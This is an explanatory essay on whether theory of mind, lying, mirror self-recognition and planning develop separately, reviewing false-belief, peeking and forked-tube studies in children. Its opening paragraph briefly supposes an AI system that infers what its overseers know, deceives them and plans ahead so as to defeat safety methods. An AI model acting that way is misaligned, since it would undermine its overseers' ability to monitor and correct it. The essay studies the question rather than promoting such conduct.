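# Whether theory of mind, deception, self-recognition and planning develop separately in children, primates and AI

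## Four abilities and what it means for them to develop separately

Psychologists study theory of mind, deception, self-recognition and planning in children and in other primates. Human adults have all four abilities. Children acquire them over several years, and other primates seem to have some of them in part, so psychologists ask whether the abilities develop separately or as parts of a single development. AI researchers ask the same question, mostly about language models (AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language). The answer matters in practice because some methods for keeping AI systems safe would fail only if a system could work out what its overseers know and expect, deceive them, and plan ahead. If such abilities always develop together, a system that shows one of them probably has the others or soon will, but if they can develop separately,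 evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest.

### The abilities and their standard tests

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others want, know and believe, and to use this to predict their behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry gives the example of an onlooker who sees a woman searching through her purse and thinks that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she believes it is in there. The ability has several levels. Children find it easier to understand that people want different things than that someone may not know something. *False-belief understanding*, the ability to grasp that someone can believe something untrue and will act on that belief, is harder still. Understanding beliefs about beliefs, such as Anna's belief that Ben thinks the shop is closed, is more advanced again.

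The standard test is a hidden-object story. Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves, and while she is away someone moves it to a cupboard. The experimenter asks where Jill will look for it. Older children say the drawer, while younger ones consistently say the cupboard, where the toy really is. In an *anticipatory-looking test*, the experimenter asks no question and instead infers what the subject expects from where it looks before the event happens, so the method also suits infants and apes.

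*Tactical deception* is behaviour that misleads another to one's own advantage, whether or not the deceiver thinks about beliefs. An ape that wandered away from hidden fruit until its rivals had gone would be deceiving them in this sense, even if it had learned only that wandering away helps it get the fruit. A *lie* also requires a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. Researchers usually study children's lies with the *peeking test*, which they call the temptation resistance paradigm. An experimenter tells a child not to look at a toy, leaves the child unwatched, and then asks whether the child looked. Some children who deny it show *leakage*, meaning that they give the lie away in later answers, for example by naming the toy they say they never saw.

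A false "no" in this test is not always a lie. Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022), in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, recall the old term "pseudo-lies" for toddlers' untrue statements that express a mistake or a wish. They also point out that only children who peek get the chance to lie about it, so the test selects for weak *inhibitory control* (the ability to hold back a strong or habitual response), even though lying may require a good deal of it. Inhibitory control is part of *executive function*, a set of control skills that also includes working memory, switching between rules and planning a sequence of steps.

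The usual measure of self-recognition is the *mark test*. An experimenter secretly puts a mark on the subject's face or another spot the subject cannot see directly, and then provides a mirror. The subject passes if it looks in the mirror and touches the mark on its own body. Passing shows that the subject connects the reflection with its body, but not that it knows its own mental states, such as being unsure or having believed something else a minute ago.

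*Planning* is choosing and ordering present steps to reach a later goal. It comes in degrees, and Voelter and Call (2014) distinguish fixing a sequence of actions before the first move from considering only the current move. *Foresight* is imagining future situations and preparing for them, and planning may or may not involve it. *Children's mental time travel into the future* quotes the psychologist Endel Tulving's example of a girl who dreams of a party where she gets no chocolate pudding because she has brought no spoon, and who goes to bed the next night holding one.

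The forked tube, shaped like an upside-down Y, is one test of foresight. The experimenter drops a ball in at the top, and it can fall from either of two exits. A child who foresees both possibilities holds a hand under each. A child who covers only one exit may have imagined only one outcome, or may be unable to coordinate two hands. To separate these explanations, Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues (2018), in *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes*, added a task with two separate tubes and a ball dropped down each. Children still needed both hands, but a ball was certain to fall from each exit. The 2.5-year-olds covered both exits much more readily in this task, so poor coordination probably does not explain their failures with the forked tube.

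### Findings that could show separateness

Five kinds of finding could suggest that two of these abilities develop separately. The simplest is a difference in age. Children recognise themselves in a mirror about two years before they pass the hidden-object story. But the mirror test requires no language, whereas the story test requires a child to follow the story, remember it and answer a question, and psychologists have argued for decades about how much of the delay comes from these demands. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes the two sides. Empiricists hold that children who begin to pass at about four have acquired a concept of belief, while nativists hold that the children already had the concept but lacked the attention and control to use it in the test. Equal ages would not show that two abilities are linked, either, since children lose their first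 milk teeth and learn to read at about the same age, though neither depends on the other.

If two tests are reliable, a weak correlation between them seems to be more direct evidence that the abilities develop separately, since children who do well on one test do hardly better than others on the second. Unreliable tests weaken any correlation, because a child who passes a test on Monday and fails it on Tuesday will not be consistent across two different tests either. A strong correlation can also mislead if older or more talkative children do better on every test.

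Selective impairment occurs when an injury or a developmental condition affects one ability and spares another. The spared ability may just be easier, or the person may reach a normal score in an unusual way.

Researchers can also train children in one ability and check whether a second improves. If the second does not improve, the children may have learned only how to answer the training questions, or the second ability may require both the first and something the training did not supply.

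The last kind of finding comes from species that have one ability without another. Such a species shows that evolution can produce the first ability alone, though the two could still depend on each other in human children. An animal may also fail a test because its body is poorly suited to the task, even if it has the ability being tested. Engelmann et al. (2021) object that apes do not naturally cover openings with their palms, so a chimpanzee that fails the forked-tube test may still have foreseen both outcomes.

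### An invented example with 100 children

The claim that two abilities are unrelated is easily confused with the claim that one is necessary but not sufficient for the other. Suppose that, of 100 children, 60 pass a false-belief test and 30 can keep up a lie without giving themselves away. If the abilities are unrelated, 30% of children in each group lie well, which is 18 of the 60 who pass and 12 of the 40 who fail. If keeping up a lie requires understanding false beliefs, all 30 good liars are among the 60 who pass.

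| | Unrelated: lie well | Unrelated: lie badly | Lying requires false belief: lie well | Lying requires false belief: lie badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass false-belief test | 18 | 42 | 30 | 30 |
| Fail false-belief test | 12 | 28 | 0 | 40 |

The totals are the same in both cases. The number of children who lie well without understanding false beliefs distinguishes them, because it is 12 if the abilities are unrelated and zero if lying depends on false-belief understanding. The 30 children who understand false beliefs but lie badly are not evidence against dependence, because they may lack something else, such as inhibitory control.

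The size of the correlation is a poor guide here. For a table with cells *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the correlation is

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)].

The correlation is 0 if the abilities are unrelated and 0.53 if lying requires false-belief understanding. If 90 children in an older group passed the false-belief test and still only 30 lied well, the correlation would drop to 0.22, even though lying would still require false-belief understanding. In real data, some children also pass by luck. If one in ten of the 40 children in the first group who fail the false-belief test passed the lying test by luck, four children would be in the cell that should be empty.

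A single ability could also leave this cell empty, with no child passing the lying test but failing the other. This would happen if both tests measured that ability and the lying test were simply harder, because every child who passed it would also pass the easier test.

### Single and double dissociations

Psychologists speak of a *dissociation* when one ability is present or intact where another is absent or impaired. A single dissociation runs in only one direction, and any single dissociation might arise just because one task is harder than the other. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), a philosophical study of how researchers reason from brain injuries, borrows the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a damaged system fails on them first, and it would be odd to conclude that the brain has separate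 systems for common and rare words.

In a *double dissociation*, some individuals have only the first of two abilities and others have only the second. Davies illustrates it with two patients. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, yet he could repeat six digits in order. His case alone does not show that the two kinds of memory are separate, because long-term memory might be short-term memory plus something more, and HM might lack only the extra part. KF, who had suffered a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but formed new long-term memories normally. This was very hard to reconcile with the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which everything reaches long-term memory through the short-term store. Nor can one task simply being harder explain both cases, because the task that was harder for HM was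 easier for KF.

However, damage to a single system can also produce this pattern. Suppose that reading survives light damage to the system but collapses under heavy damage, while drawing declines steadily. A lightly injured patient will then read better than she draws, and a heavily injured one will draw better than he reads. Davies, following Shallice, says that one patient must instead read better than the other and also draw worse. Different amounts of damage to a single system cannot produce that result, provided that more damage never improves performance.

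Even a crossover does not establish two wholly separate systems. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Both people use the same digestive system for the two foods, apart from some small chemical differences. Back-up strategies can also produce the pattern. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can hardly write on a blackboard, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit. Healthy people use their right hand and legs for both tasks. Davies also treats double dissociation as evidence that can make one explanation better than its rivals, but not as proof. That seems about right, because a double dissociation answers the objection that one task is simply harder than the other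 but does not show how far the two abilities rely on the same mechanisms.

### From injured adults to growing children

Neuropsychologists developed this reasoning for adults whose minds had grown normally before an injury, and whether it applies to children is disputed. *Development itself is the key to understanding developmental disorders* (Karmiloff-Smith, 1998) describes the usual argument. Double dissociations in injured adults suggest that the mind contains *modules*, components that each do one job fairly independently. Some developmental disorders show similar dissociations, from which proponents of the argument conclude that modules are inborn and that a disorder is a mixture of damaged and intact modules.

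Karmiloff-Smith accepts that the reasoning may hold for adults, but she thinks development can produce modules. One of her examples is a simple computer network with two channels that received identical input and differed only in how fast their activity changed. As the network learned, the fast channel came to represent where an object was and the slow one what it was. Brain damage in adults can impair the ability to locate objects without impairing the ability to identify them, or the reverse, but the modellers had not built this division into the network.

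In *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002) give the name *Residual Normality* to the assumption that when one part of the mind fails to develop, the rest still develops normally and independently of the failure. They caution against it with the case of Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder. People with the syndrome have poor spatial skills but scored in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition, and researchers took that ability to be spared. Closer study found that the normal scores came from an unusual process. People with the syndrome were better at recognizing faces that a single feature identifies than faces that depend on the arrangement of features, a difference that control subjects did not show.

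Jackson and Coltheart, whose position Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith discuss, defend the older approach. They hold that researchers can establish what is wrong with a mind now without settling how it got that way. A direct reply, *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003), denies that there is evidence for a fundamentally different architecture in any developmental disorder. The *Commentary on Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith*, however, describes a single network that forms the past tense of English verbs and showed opposite deficits despite having no modules. Deleting connections mainly harmed irregular verbs, while a simulated hearing problem mainly harmed regular ones.

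In *Does the Study of Autism Justify Minimalist Innate Modularity?*, Baron-Cohen (1998) doubts that children are born with a complete theory-of-mind module, since it would have to contain the whole set of mental-state concepts in advance. He proposes that they are born with simpler mechanisms that draw their attention to eyes and purposeful movement, and another that registers when two people are attending to the same thing, and that theory of mind develops from these through learning. As evidence that theory of mind is separate from other abilities, he cites a double dissociation with executive function. Some patients with Tourette syndrome had impaired executive function but intact theory of mind, while a university academic with Asperger syndrome had intact executive function but impaired theory of mind.

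Baron-Cohen concedes that such cases cannot show whether a module is inborn or acquired. The face-recognition findings suggest that people with a developmental disorder may also reach a normal theory-of-mind score by other means, so a normal score may not mean that the ability is intact. Still, his narrower argument is persuasive, because a general learning ability doesn't easily explain why someone would excel at physics and struggle with people.

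Abilities that can develop separately may still tend to go together. *Developmental cognitive genetics* discusses twin studies of specific language impairment, a disorder of language development, in which weak verbal short-term memory and weak grammar were both heritable but appeared to involve different genes. Such deficits can occur alone, but they often occur in the same child, and researchers who look only for the rare children with a single deficit miss why the combination is so common.

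## The ages at which children recognise themselves, understand false beliefs and plan

In the most widely used tests, children recognise themselves in a mirror by about 2, but they do not understand false beliefs or prepare for later needs until about 4. However, researchers use several tests of each ability, and children may pass one years before another.

### Mirrors, videos and photographs

Gordon Gallup devised the mark test for chimpanzees, and Amsterdam (1972) adapted it for infants in *Mirror self-image reactions before age two*. Mothers marked the side of the child's nose with rouge, as *Just Before I Recognize Myself* describes. Later researchers have mostly found that children begin to touch the mark between 18 and 24 months.

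Not all children recognise themselves in a mirror by their second birthday. In *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues (2015) asked parents to wipe their child's nose or cheek with a cloth that left a lipstick mark. The experimenter then made sure the child looked in the mirror at least three times. At 24 months, 68% of 69 children touched the mark (85% of the girls and 51% of the boys).

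Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonniere (1996), in *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, compared the usual mark test with an alternative procedure and found that the usual test misses some 18-month-olds who recognise themselves. A child might, for example, notice the mark but see no reason to touch it. Experience seems to affect the age at which children recognise themselves. Neuroscience News' *Touch and See* reports an experiment in which researchers used vibrating discs to get toddlers to touch their faces. Those who touched their faces more often recognised themselves about two months earlier than is typical.

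Recognising yourself in a recording is harder than in a mirror. A mirror image moves whenever the child moves, so the child can use this match to work out who the image shows. With a recording, the child has to recognise the figure by its looks, realise that it shows them as they were a few minutes ago, and infer that whatever was on their head then is probably still there.

In *Self-Recognition in Young Children Using Delayed versus Live Feedback* (1996), Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux filmed 42 children aged 2 to 4 during a game in which an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on each child's head. Three minutes later they played the tape to the child. None of the 2-year-olds reached for the sticker, compared with 25% of the 3-year-olds and 75% of the 4-year-olds. In a second experiment, which used Polaroid photographs with 60 children, 37% of the 3-year-olds and 87% of the 4-year-olds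 reached up, although 85% of the 3-year-olds could find the sticker with a mirror. In a third, with 48 children aged 2½ to 3½, 67% of those who saw live video found the sticker, compared with 37% of those who saw a delayed recording, so the screen alone does not explain the difficulty.

Povinelli's explanation is that 2-year-olds have a sense of themselves only in the present. At about 4, on this view, children come to understand that their past, present and future selves are the same person. Suddendorf, in *Children's Understanding of the Relation Between Delayed Video Representation and Current Reality*, tested this with a clever control. He gave 40 children the sticker test and also a version in which an experimenter secretly put a teddy bear in a box that the camera could see but the child could not. If children's trouble was with their own past selves, they should have found the teddy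 more easily than the sticker. They did not:

| | Found the sticker from the video | Found the teddy from the video |
|---|---|---|
| 3-year-olds | 55% | 50% |
| 4-year-olds | 75% | 80% |

Almost all the children who failed with the video succeeded once they had a mirror. Suddendorf concludes that young children have a general difficulty using surprising information from a recording to work out how things are now. That seems to me the right reading of the numbers, and a photograph experiment fits it too.

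In *Young children's understanding of photo self-representations*, 3-year-olds reliably reached for a sticker they saw in a recent photograph only if an experimenter had first shown them how a photograph can help them find an object in the room. The usual age of 4 therefore probably reflects, at least partly, when children learn to use recordings as evidence about the present.

### The Maxi story and its variants

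Wimmer and Perner (1983) devised the first widely used version of the hidden-object story. In PsyBlog's account of it, a boy called Maxi sees his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and she moves it to another cupboard while he is out playing.

Each child heard two such stories. According to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, no child aged 3 to 4 answered both correctly, while 57% of those aged 4 to 6 and 86% of those aged 6 to 9 did. Poor memory explains few of the errors, because the 4- to 6-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the original location in only about 20% of cases. The character then wanted either to mislead a rival or to help a friend. Because he was wrong about where the object was, he would accidentally send the rival to the right place or the friend to the wrong one. Children who had passed the first question worked this out 85% of the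 time, whatever their age.

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies. Their main analysis covered 362 groups of children who had answered questions about someone else's false belief. If *p* is the proportion of correct answers, the line that best fits the results is

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months.

At 44 months, children are as likely to be right as wrong on false-belief tasks. Another year multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.94, so about 75% of answers are correct at 56 months. Children of 41 months and younger do worse than chance because they consistently name the object's real location instead of guessing. From 48 months, children do better than chance.

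Some changes to the task make it easier. If half of a group of 44-month-olds pass the ordinary version, about two-thirds pass when someone moves the object to trick Maxi. The gain is about the same if the child helps to move the object, if the experimenter states or pictures Maxi's belief, or if the object is gone by the time of the question. Asking where Maxi will look *first* helps only older children. It makes no difference whether Maxi is a puppet, a real person or a character on video, or whether the experimenter asks what he will think, say or do. Children do equally well on a test in which they find sweets in a crayon box and must say what someone who has not looked inside will expect to find.

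The helpful changes raise scores by a similar amount at every age. Wellman and colleagues take this as evidence that children acquire a new concept of belief. If 3-year-olds already had the concept and were held back only by the task's demands, easier versions should help them more than older children and lift them above chance. Even with the helpful features combined, the model predicts above-chance answers only from 40 months. But Bloom and German (2000) point out that the task is difficult even for a child who knows that beliefs can be false, and the easier versions do not remove all of its other demands. The meta-analysis therefore shows that children improve greatly between 3 and 5, but not that a new concept is the only cause.

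There is also a reason to think that 4 is too early. In 98% of the false-belief conditions that Wellman and colleagues examined, children had only two answers to choose from. A child could reason that Maxi did not see the chocolate move and so will get it wrong, and then choose the empty cupboard without considering what Maxi believes. Adding a third location makes this shortcut unreliable because there are two wrong places to look. Medical Xpress' *Children do not understand concept of others having false beliefs* (2021), which covers research by Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues, reports that children do not reliably pass this version until they are 6 or 7.

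### Infants' looks

Other psychologists think that children understand false beliefs well before age 4. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) argue that answering an experimenter's question may use up most of a young child's mental resources, leaving too little for thinking about the belief. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) asked no questions and instead relied on infants' tendency to look longer at surprising events. A woman put a toy watermelon in one box, and it moved to another while closed doors blocked her view. The 15-month-olds looked longer if she then reached into the box that now held it than if she reached into the box where she had left it, as though they expected her to act on a false belief.

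Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, could not reproduce this pattern with 18-month-olds, whose looking times suggested no clear expectation. They had more success with a helping task. One experimenter left a toy tiger in a box and went out of the room, and another moved it to a second box while she was away. When she came back and tugged at the first box, which was now locked, 59 of 94 infants went to the box that held the tiger. They may have understood that she believed the tiger was in the first box, or only that she wanted it and did not know where it was. Powell and colleagues suggest that infants of this age may notice that someone is ignorant without tracking what that person falsely believes.

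Southgate et al. (2007) used anticipatory looking to test where 25-month-olds expected a woman to reach for a ball. In the video clips, she stands behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet puts the ball in one box, the windows light up with a chime, and she reaches through the window above the ball. After two practice clips, the puppet removes the ball while she is looking away. In one version, she has already seen the puppet move it from the left box to the right. In the other, she has seen it only in the left box, and the puppet moves it to the right after she looks away, then removes it. A toddler who always looked to the ball's last hiding place would be right only in the first version. Most of the 20 toddlers whose results counted looked to the window above the box where she had last seen the ball.

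Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, tried to repeat this experiment in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. They tested 160 toddlers in Copenhagen and Budapest and got usable looks from 90. The main analysis included the 49 who looked to the correct window in the second practice clip. Of these, 22 looked to the correct window in the false-belief clip, which is no better than chance.

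The failed replication could mean that 2-year-olds do not understand false beliefs and the original result was luck, or that the clips are a poor way to find out what toddlers expect. Kampis and colleagues favour caution, because only 54% of the toddlers looked correctly in the practice clip, where they did not need to consider a false belief. If toddlers' looks do not show that they expect a reach in this simpler case, their looks cannot show whether they understand false beliefs. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, also failed to find the effect in 78 toddlers but did find it in 115 adults, though many of their participants failed the practice clips too.

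A large collaboration called ManyBabies 2 then made new clips and began with a simpler test, whether people distinguish between someone who knows where something is and someone who does not. In pilot studies, toddlers did look ahead to where a character was going, which answers part of the objection about practice clips. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) reports the main results. The 703 adults looked ahead differently depending on whether the character knew or did not know, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. The collaboration leaves open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or the test failed to reveal it. The evidence that 2-year-olds understand false beliefs is now weak, though these experiments do not show that they lack that understanding.

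Looks and answers can still differ in slightly older children. Schuwerk and colleagues describe an experiment by Clements and Perner (1994) about a mouse whose cheese is moved without his knowledge. Most young 3-year-olds looked towards the exit that matched the mouse's false belief, but named the other exit when the experimenter asked. Children under 3 showed no such sign of understanding.

### Preparing for the future

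Atance and Meltzoff (2005) asked preschoolers what they would need on an imagined trip, such as a coat for a snowy place. A child might choose the coat because coats go with snow, without imagining being cold. Suddendorf, Nielsen and von Gehlen (2011) made this less likely by giving children an unfamiliar puzzle that they could not yet solve. Fifteen minutes later, in a different room, the children chose an object to take back to the puzzle. Across three experiments with 170 children, 4-year-olds chose the useful object more often than chance and 3-year-olds did not. Without a delay, the 3-year-olds also chose well, so they had understood the puzzle.

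Young children who fail planning tests may have forgotten the problem they were supposed to plan for. In *Assessing the role of memory in preschoolers' performance on episodic foresight tasks*, researchers asked 48 children aged 3 to 5 to choose something to solve a problem, and also asked what the problem had been. Older children chose better and remembered better, but the age difference in choices was no longer significant once the researchers took memory into account. Tests that ask children to describe future events make different demands, including storytelling. Blankenship and Kibbe (2021) report that 3-year-olds find this harder than 4-year-olds do, and that children reliably use memories of past events to predict future ones by about 5.

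The forked tube avoids most of these problems. Redshaw and colleagues note that it needs few verbal instructions, that the child prepares in the same place where the ball drops, and that covering a second exit takes almost no extra effort. According to *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*, 2½-year-olds almost always cover only one exit and miss the ball about half the time. Some 2-year-olds learn to cover both after repeated drops, but others go back to covering one. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* summarises research showing that, by age 4, children cover both exits on the first drop and keep doing so.

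Younger children may fail because they imagine one outcome and treat it as a fact. In an experiment in *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3*, a child knew that one coin was in a single chest and another was in one of a pair of chests. He correctly chose to throw away one of the pair, but explained that the coin was in the other, which he could not have known. So a child can choose correctly while making the same mistake that leads children to cover only one exit.

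Unlike these tests, Tim Shallice's Tower of London can require a long sequence of steps. The player rearranges coloured balls on three pegs to match a model, moving one ball at a time and using as few moves as possible. Sometimes the best first move takes a ball away from where it must end up, so a player who considers only the current move will go wrong. Children don't all pass at a single age, because problems can need as few as two moves or as many as five. Preschoolers can solve some of the shortest problems, and children continue to improve on longer ones during their school years.

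### How the choice of test changes the order

Children seem to understand beliefs before they can plan when the two-location Maxi story is compared with the longer Tower of London problems. The order reverses when the three-location story is compared with the forked tube, because children cover both of the tube's exits at 4 but do not reliably pass the three-location story until 6 or 7. The apparent order may therefore reflect the choice of tests rather than the order in which the abilities develop.

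The order in which self-recognition and false-belief understanding appear also depends on the tests used. Children pass the mirror test long before the Maxi story, but they can use a delayed video to find the sticker only at about the age they pass the story. If the results with 15-month-olds had held up, false-belief understanding would even have come before mirror self-recognition. A difference in age is more informative when two tests differ only in the ability they measure, as Suddendorf's sticker and teddy tests nearly did. The usual tests of self-recognition, false belief and planning differ in many other ways.

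| Ability | Test | Typical age of success | Other demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Mark test with a mirror | 18–24 months | Wanting to touch the mark |
| Self-recognition | Recent photograph, after a demonstration | About 3 | Using a picture to guide a search |
| Self-recognition | Video from three minutes earlier | About 4 | Using a recording to learn about the present |
| False-belief understanding | Infant looking tests | Reported at 15 and 25 months; later attempts failed | Paying attention and looking ahead |
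| False-belief understanding | Maxi story, two locations | About 4 | Following the story and remembering both locations |
| False-belief understanding | Maxi story, three locations | 6–7 | The same, with one more location |
| Foresight | Forked tube | About 4 | Using both hands |
| Foresight | Choosing an object to use later | About 4 | Remembering the problem |
| Foresight | Describing future events | About 5 | Telling a story |
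| Planning a sequence | Tower of London | Preschool years for the shortest problems, later for longer ones | Keeping several moves in mind |

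## When children start to lie, and how well they do it

Some 2-year-olds falsely deny breaking a rule, about two years before most children pass the Maxi story. If these denials are lies, some children try to give other people false beliefs before they can work out what someone with a false belief will do. But the denials might instead be mistakes or express a wish.

Researchers who watch children at home report many early lies. Newton, Reddy and Bull (2000) recorded a 30-month-old boy deceiving people on 37 occasions, according to Secular Frontier's *Why be Skeptical?* (2014), a blog post that quotes the research at length. Wilson, Smith and Ross (2003) observed families and heard at least one lie from 65% of the children at age 2 and from 94% at age 4. However, an observer at home often cannot tell whether a child is lying or has forgotten what happened, whereas in the peeking test a camera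 records what the child did.

### The peeking test with 2- and 3-year-olds

Evans and Lee (2013) adapted the peeking test for 65 children aged 2 and 3. An experimenter put a toy behind the child and played a sound that went with it, such as quacking for a duck, and the child guessed what the toy was. After two correct guesses, the experimenter said she had to fetch a storybook and told the child not to turn around. She then put out a third toy and played music that gave no clue to what it was. Because the children were young, she stayed in the room and rummaged in a bin for a minute with her back to them. She closed the bin loudly, turned around, covered the toy with a cloth and asked whether the child had peeked, and then what the child thought the toy was.

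Of the 65 children, 52 peeked, and 45 of these were facing the right way again by the time the experimenter turned around, so most of them probably understood the rule. When she asked whether they had peeked, 40% of the peekers denied it. The rate was between 25% and 33% in the younger age groups, but nine of the ten peekers aged 43 to 48 months denied it.

The researchers also tested the children's executive function. In one test, described in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three* (Jarrett, 2013), children had to point to small pictures of fruit and ignore larger ones. Children who did well on it were more likely to lie, even after the researchers accounted for age, but children who were better at waiting for a gift were not. Evans and Lee conclude that the youngest children may be honest only because they lack the control skills to lie. *The Development of Lie-telling*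 (Williams, 2015) reports similar results in children aged 2½ to 3½. The 29% of peekers who lied had better inhibitory control and planning than those who confessed, but did no better on tests of theory of mind.

Denials become more common as children grow older. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that 20–30% of children who peek deny it at age 2, 50–60% at 4 and more than 80% after 5. Evans and Lee's rate of nine in ten just before age 4 is well above this trend, but it comes from only ten children.

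### Children who confess to something they did not do

Evans and Lee had only 13 children who did not peek, too few to check whether toddlers simply tend to answer "yes". Białecka-Pikul and colleagues had 163 non-peekers among the 252 Polish children they tested at age 2½. They hid the toys in a box with slots, so a child had to look through a slot or lift the box to peek, and only 35% did. The non-peekers had shown stronger inhibitory control at age 2, when they waited an average of 73 seconds for a snack, compared with 47 seconds for the peekers.

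By the researchers' count, 27% of the peekers lied and 40% of the non-peekers falsely confessed to peeking. But only 12 of the 24 children they counted as liars actually said "no". The other 12 gave no answer at first and then did not name the toy bear in the box. Not naming the bear is poor evidence of a lie, because 15 of the 25 peekers who admitted peeking did not name it either when asked. The researchers never asked 28 other peekers, who had left the bear in plain view, to name the toy.

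It is more informative to compare only the children who answered "yes" or "no":

| | Said they had peeked | Said they had not | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peeked | 25 | 12 | 32% |
| Did not peek | 65 | 60 | 52% |

Children who had not peeked gave false answers more often than those who had. The correlation between peeking and saying "yes" was only 0.13, and a correlation this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

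These figures could arise even if no child lied. Suppose that, among both peekers and non-peekers, 16% of the children told the truth and the other 84% answered without regard to what they had done, saying "yes" 62% of the time. Then 52% of the non-peekers would say "yes", all of them from the second group. Among the peekers, the 16% who told the truth would also say "yes", bringing the total to 68%. Both percentages match the table. Some of the children may still have lied, but their answers don't show it.

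A tendency to say "yes" would reduce false denials, because some children who meant to lie would seem to confess. If the tendency fades with age, denials will rise even if children become no more willing to lie. Ahern, Lyon and Quas (2011), in *Young Children's Emerging Ability to Make False Statements*, measured this tendency by asking children whether they had a cow while they looked at a picture of a different animal. Children younger than about 3½ correctly said "no" only 48% of the time, compared with 82% in the next year of age and 96% in the year after. Part of the early rise in denials may therefore come from children learning to answer "no" at all. The denials of 5-year-olds are much harder to explain as errors, because children of that age rarely get such simple questions wrong.

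Białecka-Pikul and colleagues found no difference in inhibitory control between children who lied about peeking and those who confessed, which seems to conflict with Evans and Lee. But they had scores at age 2½ for only 11 children who lied and 13 who confessed, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

### Wishes and plain falsehoods

A child may also say "no" because she wishes she had not peeked. Ahern and colleagues point out that children first use "no" to express what they want and only later to deny a fact. Polak and Harris (1999) had tried to rule out the possibility that children forget what they did. They encouraged some children to touch a toy guitar and forbade others to touch it. All of the encouraged children who touched it said so, while many of the forbidden ones denied it, so forgetting does not explain the denials. But touching was bad only for the children who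 had been told not to. The same pattern would appear if children answered according to whether touching was good or bad, without thinking about what had happened.

Ahern and colleagues tested when children can knowingly say something false. They gave 158 children a game in which they won a coin whenever they claimed to have a picture of a bird, though most of the pictures showed fish. They meant the question about winning to be the easiest, since a child could answer it by thinking only of the prize. The table shows the average share of answers that fitted the false claim. Guessing would produce about 50% on the first two kinds of question.

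| Question about a picture of a fish | 2 years 7 months to 3 years 6 months | 3 years 7 months to 4 years 6 months | 4 years 7 months to 5 years 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you win?" or "Do you lose?" | 67% | 83% | 84% |
| "Do you have a bird?" or "Do you have a fish?" | 53% | 79% | 85% |
| "What do you have?" | 35% | 73% | 87% |

One of the 41 youngest children kept up the claim on every question, compared with 31% of the middle group and 50% of the oldest. Some of the youngest may have misunderstood the game, but even among children who answered correctly when the picture really was a bird, the age difference remained on the two harder kinds of question.

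The experimenter had told the children to claim they had a bird, so they did not have to deceive her or think about her beliefs. Many of the youngest still could not say "bird" while looking at a fish. The peeking test is easier in this respect, because the child denies something that is already over and out of sight.

### Keeping a lie consistent

*It takes one to know one*, by Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, summarises the three stages into which Talwar and Lee (2008) divide the development of lying. *Primary lies* begin at about 2, when some children deny what they did without necessarily meaning to mislead anyone. From 3 or 4, children tell *secondary lies*, in which they deny what they did and try to look honest but contradict themselves when questioned further. *Tertiary lies* appear between 6 and 8, when children can fit a lie to what the listener already knows and keep their later answers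 consistent.

The last two stages differ mainly in leakage. Trum, describing Talwar's research at McGill University, gives the example of a child who denies having looked at a toy and then guesses that it is a red doggie. When asked why, the child says, "Because I saw it!"

In Evans and Lee's experiment, 76% of the liars named the toy. Lifespan Cognition's *The emerging ability to maintain lies in pre-school aged children* describes a preschool study with 50 liars, of whom 18 kept up the lie and the other 64% gave themselves away. According to Klafka's *The development of lying in young children* (2021), most liars aged 3 to 5 name the toy, whereas those aged 6 and 7 tend to say they don't know or name a different toy. Children become even better at lying at about 7 or 8.

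To avoid leakage, a child must notice that the obvious answer would give her away. If she says the toy is a dog, the experimenter will wonder how she knows. So she has to consider what the experimenter believes she knows, which is a belief about a belief. Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) found that children who understood beliefs about beliefs were better at keeping their answers consistent. Williams found the same link in 6- to 12-year-olds who had politely pretended to like a disappointing gift.

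A liar must also hold back the true answer and prepare another. The preschool study found that inhibition and planning were associated with keeping up a lie, but verbal working memory was not. It measured planning by how quickly children solved the Tower of London puzzle and how many moves they needed. Lifespan Cognition objects that neither measures planning directly. A child who moves the balls by trial and error may still finish quickly.

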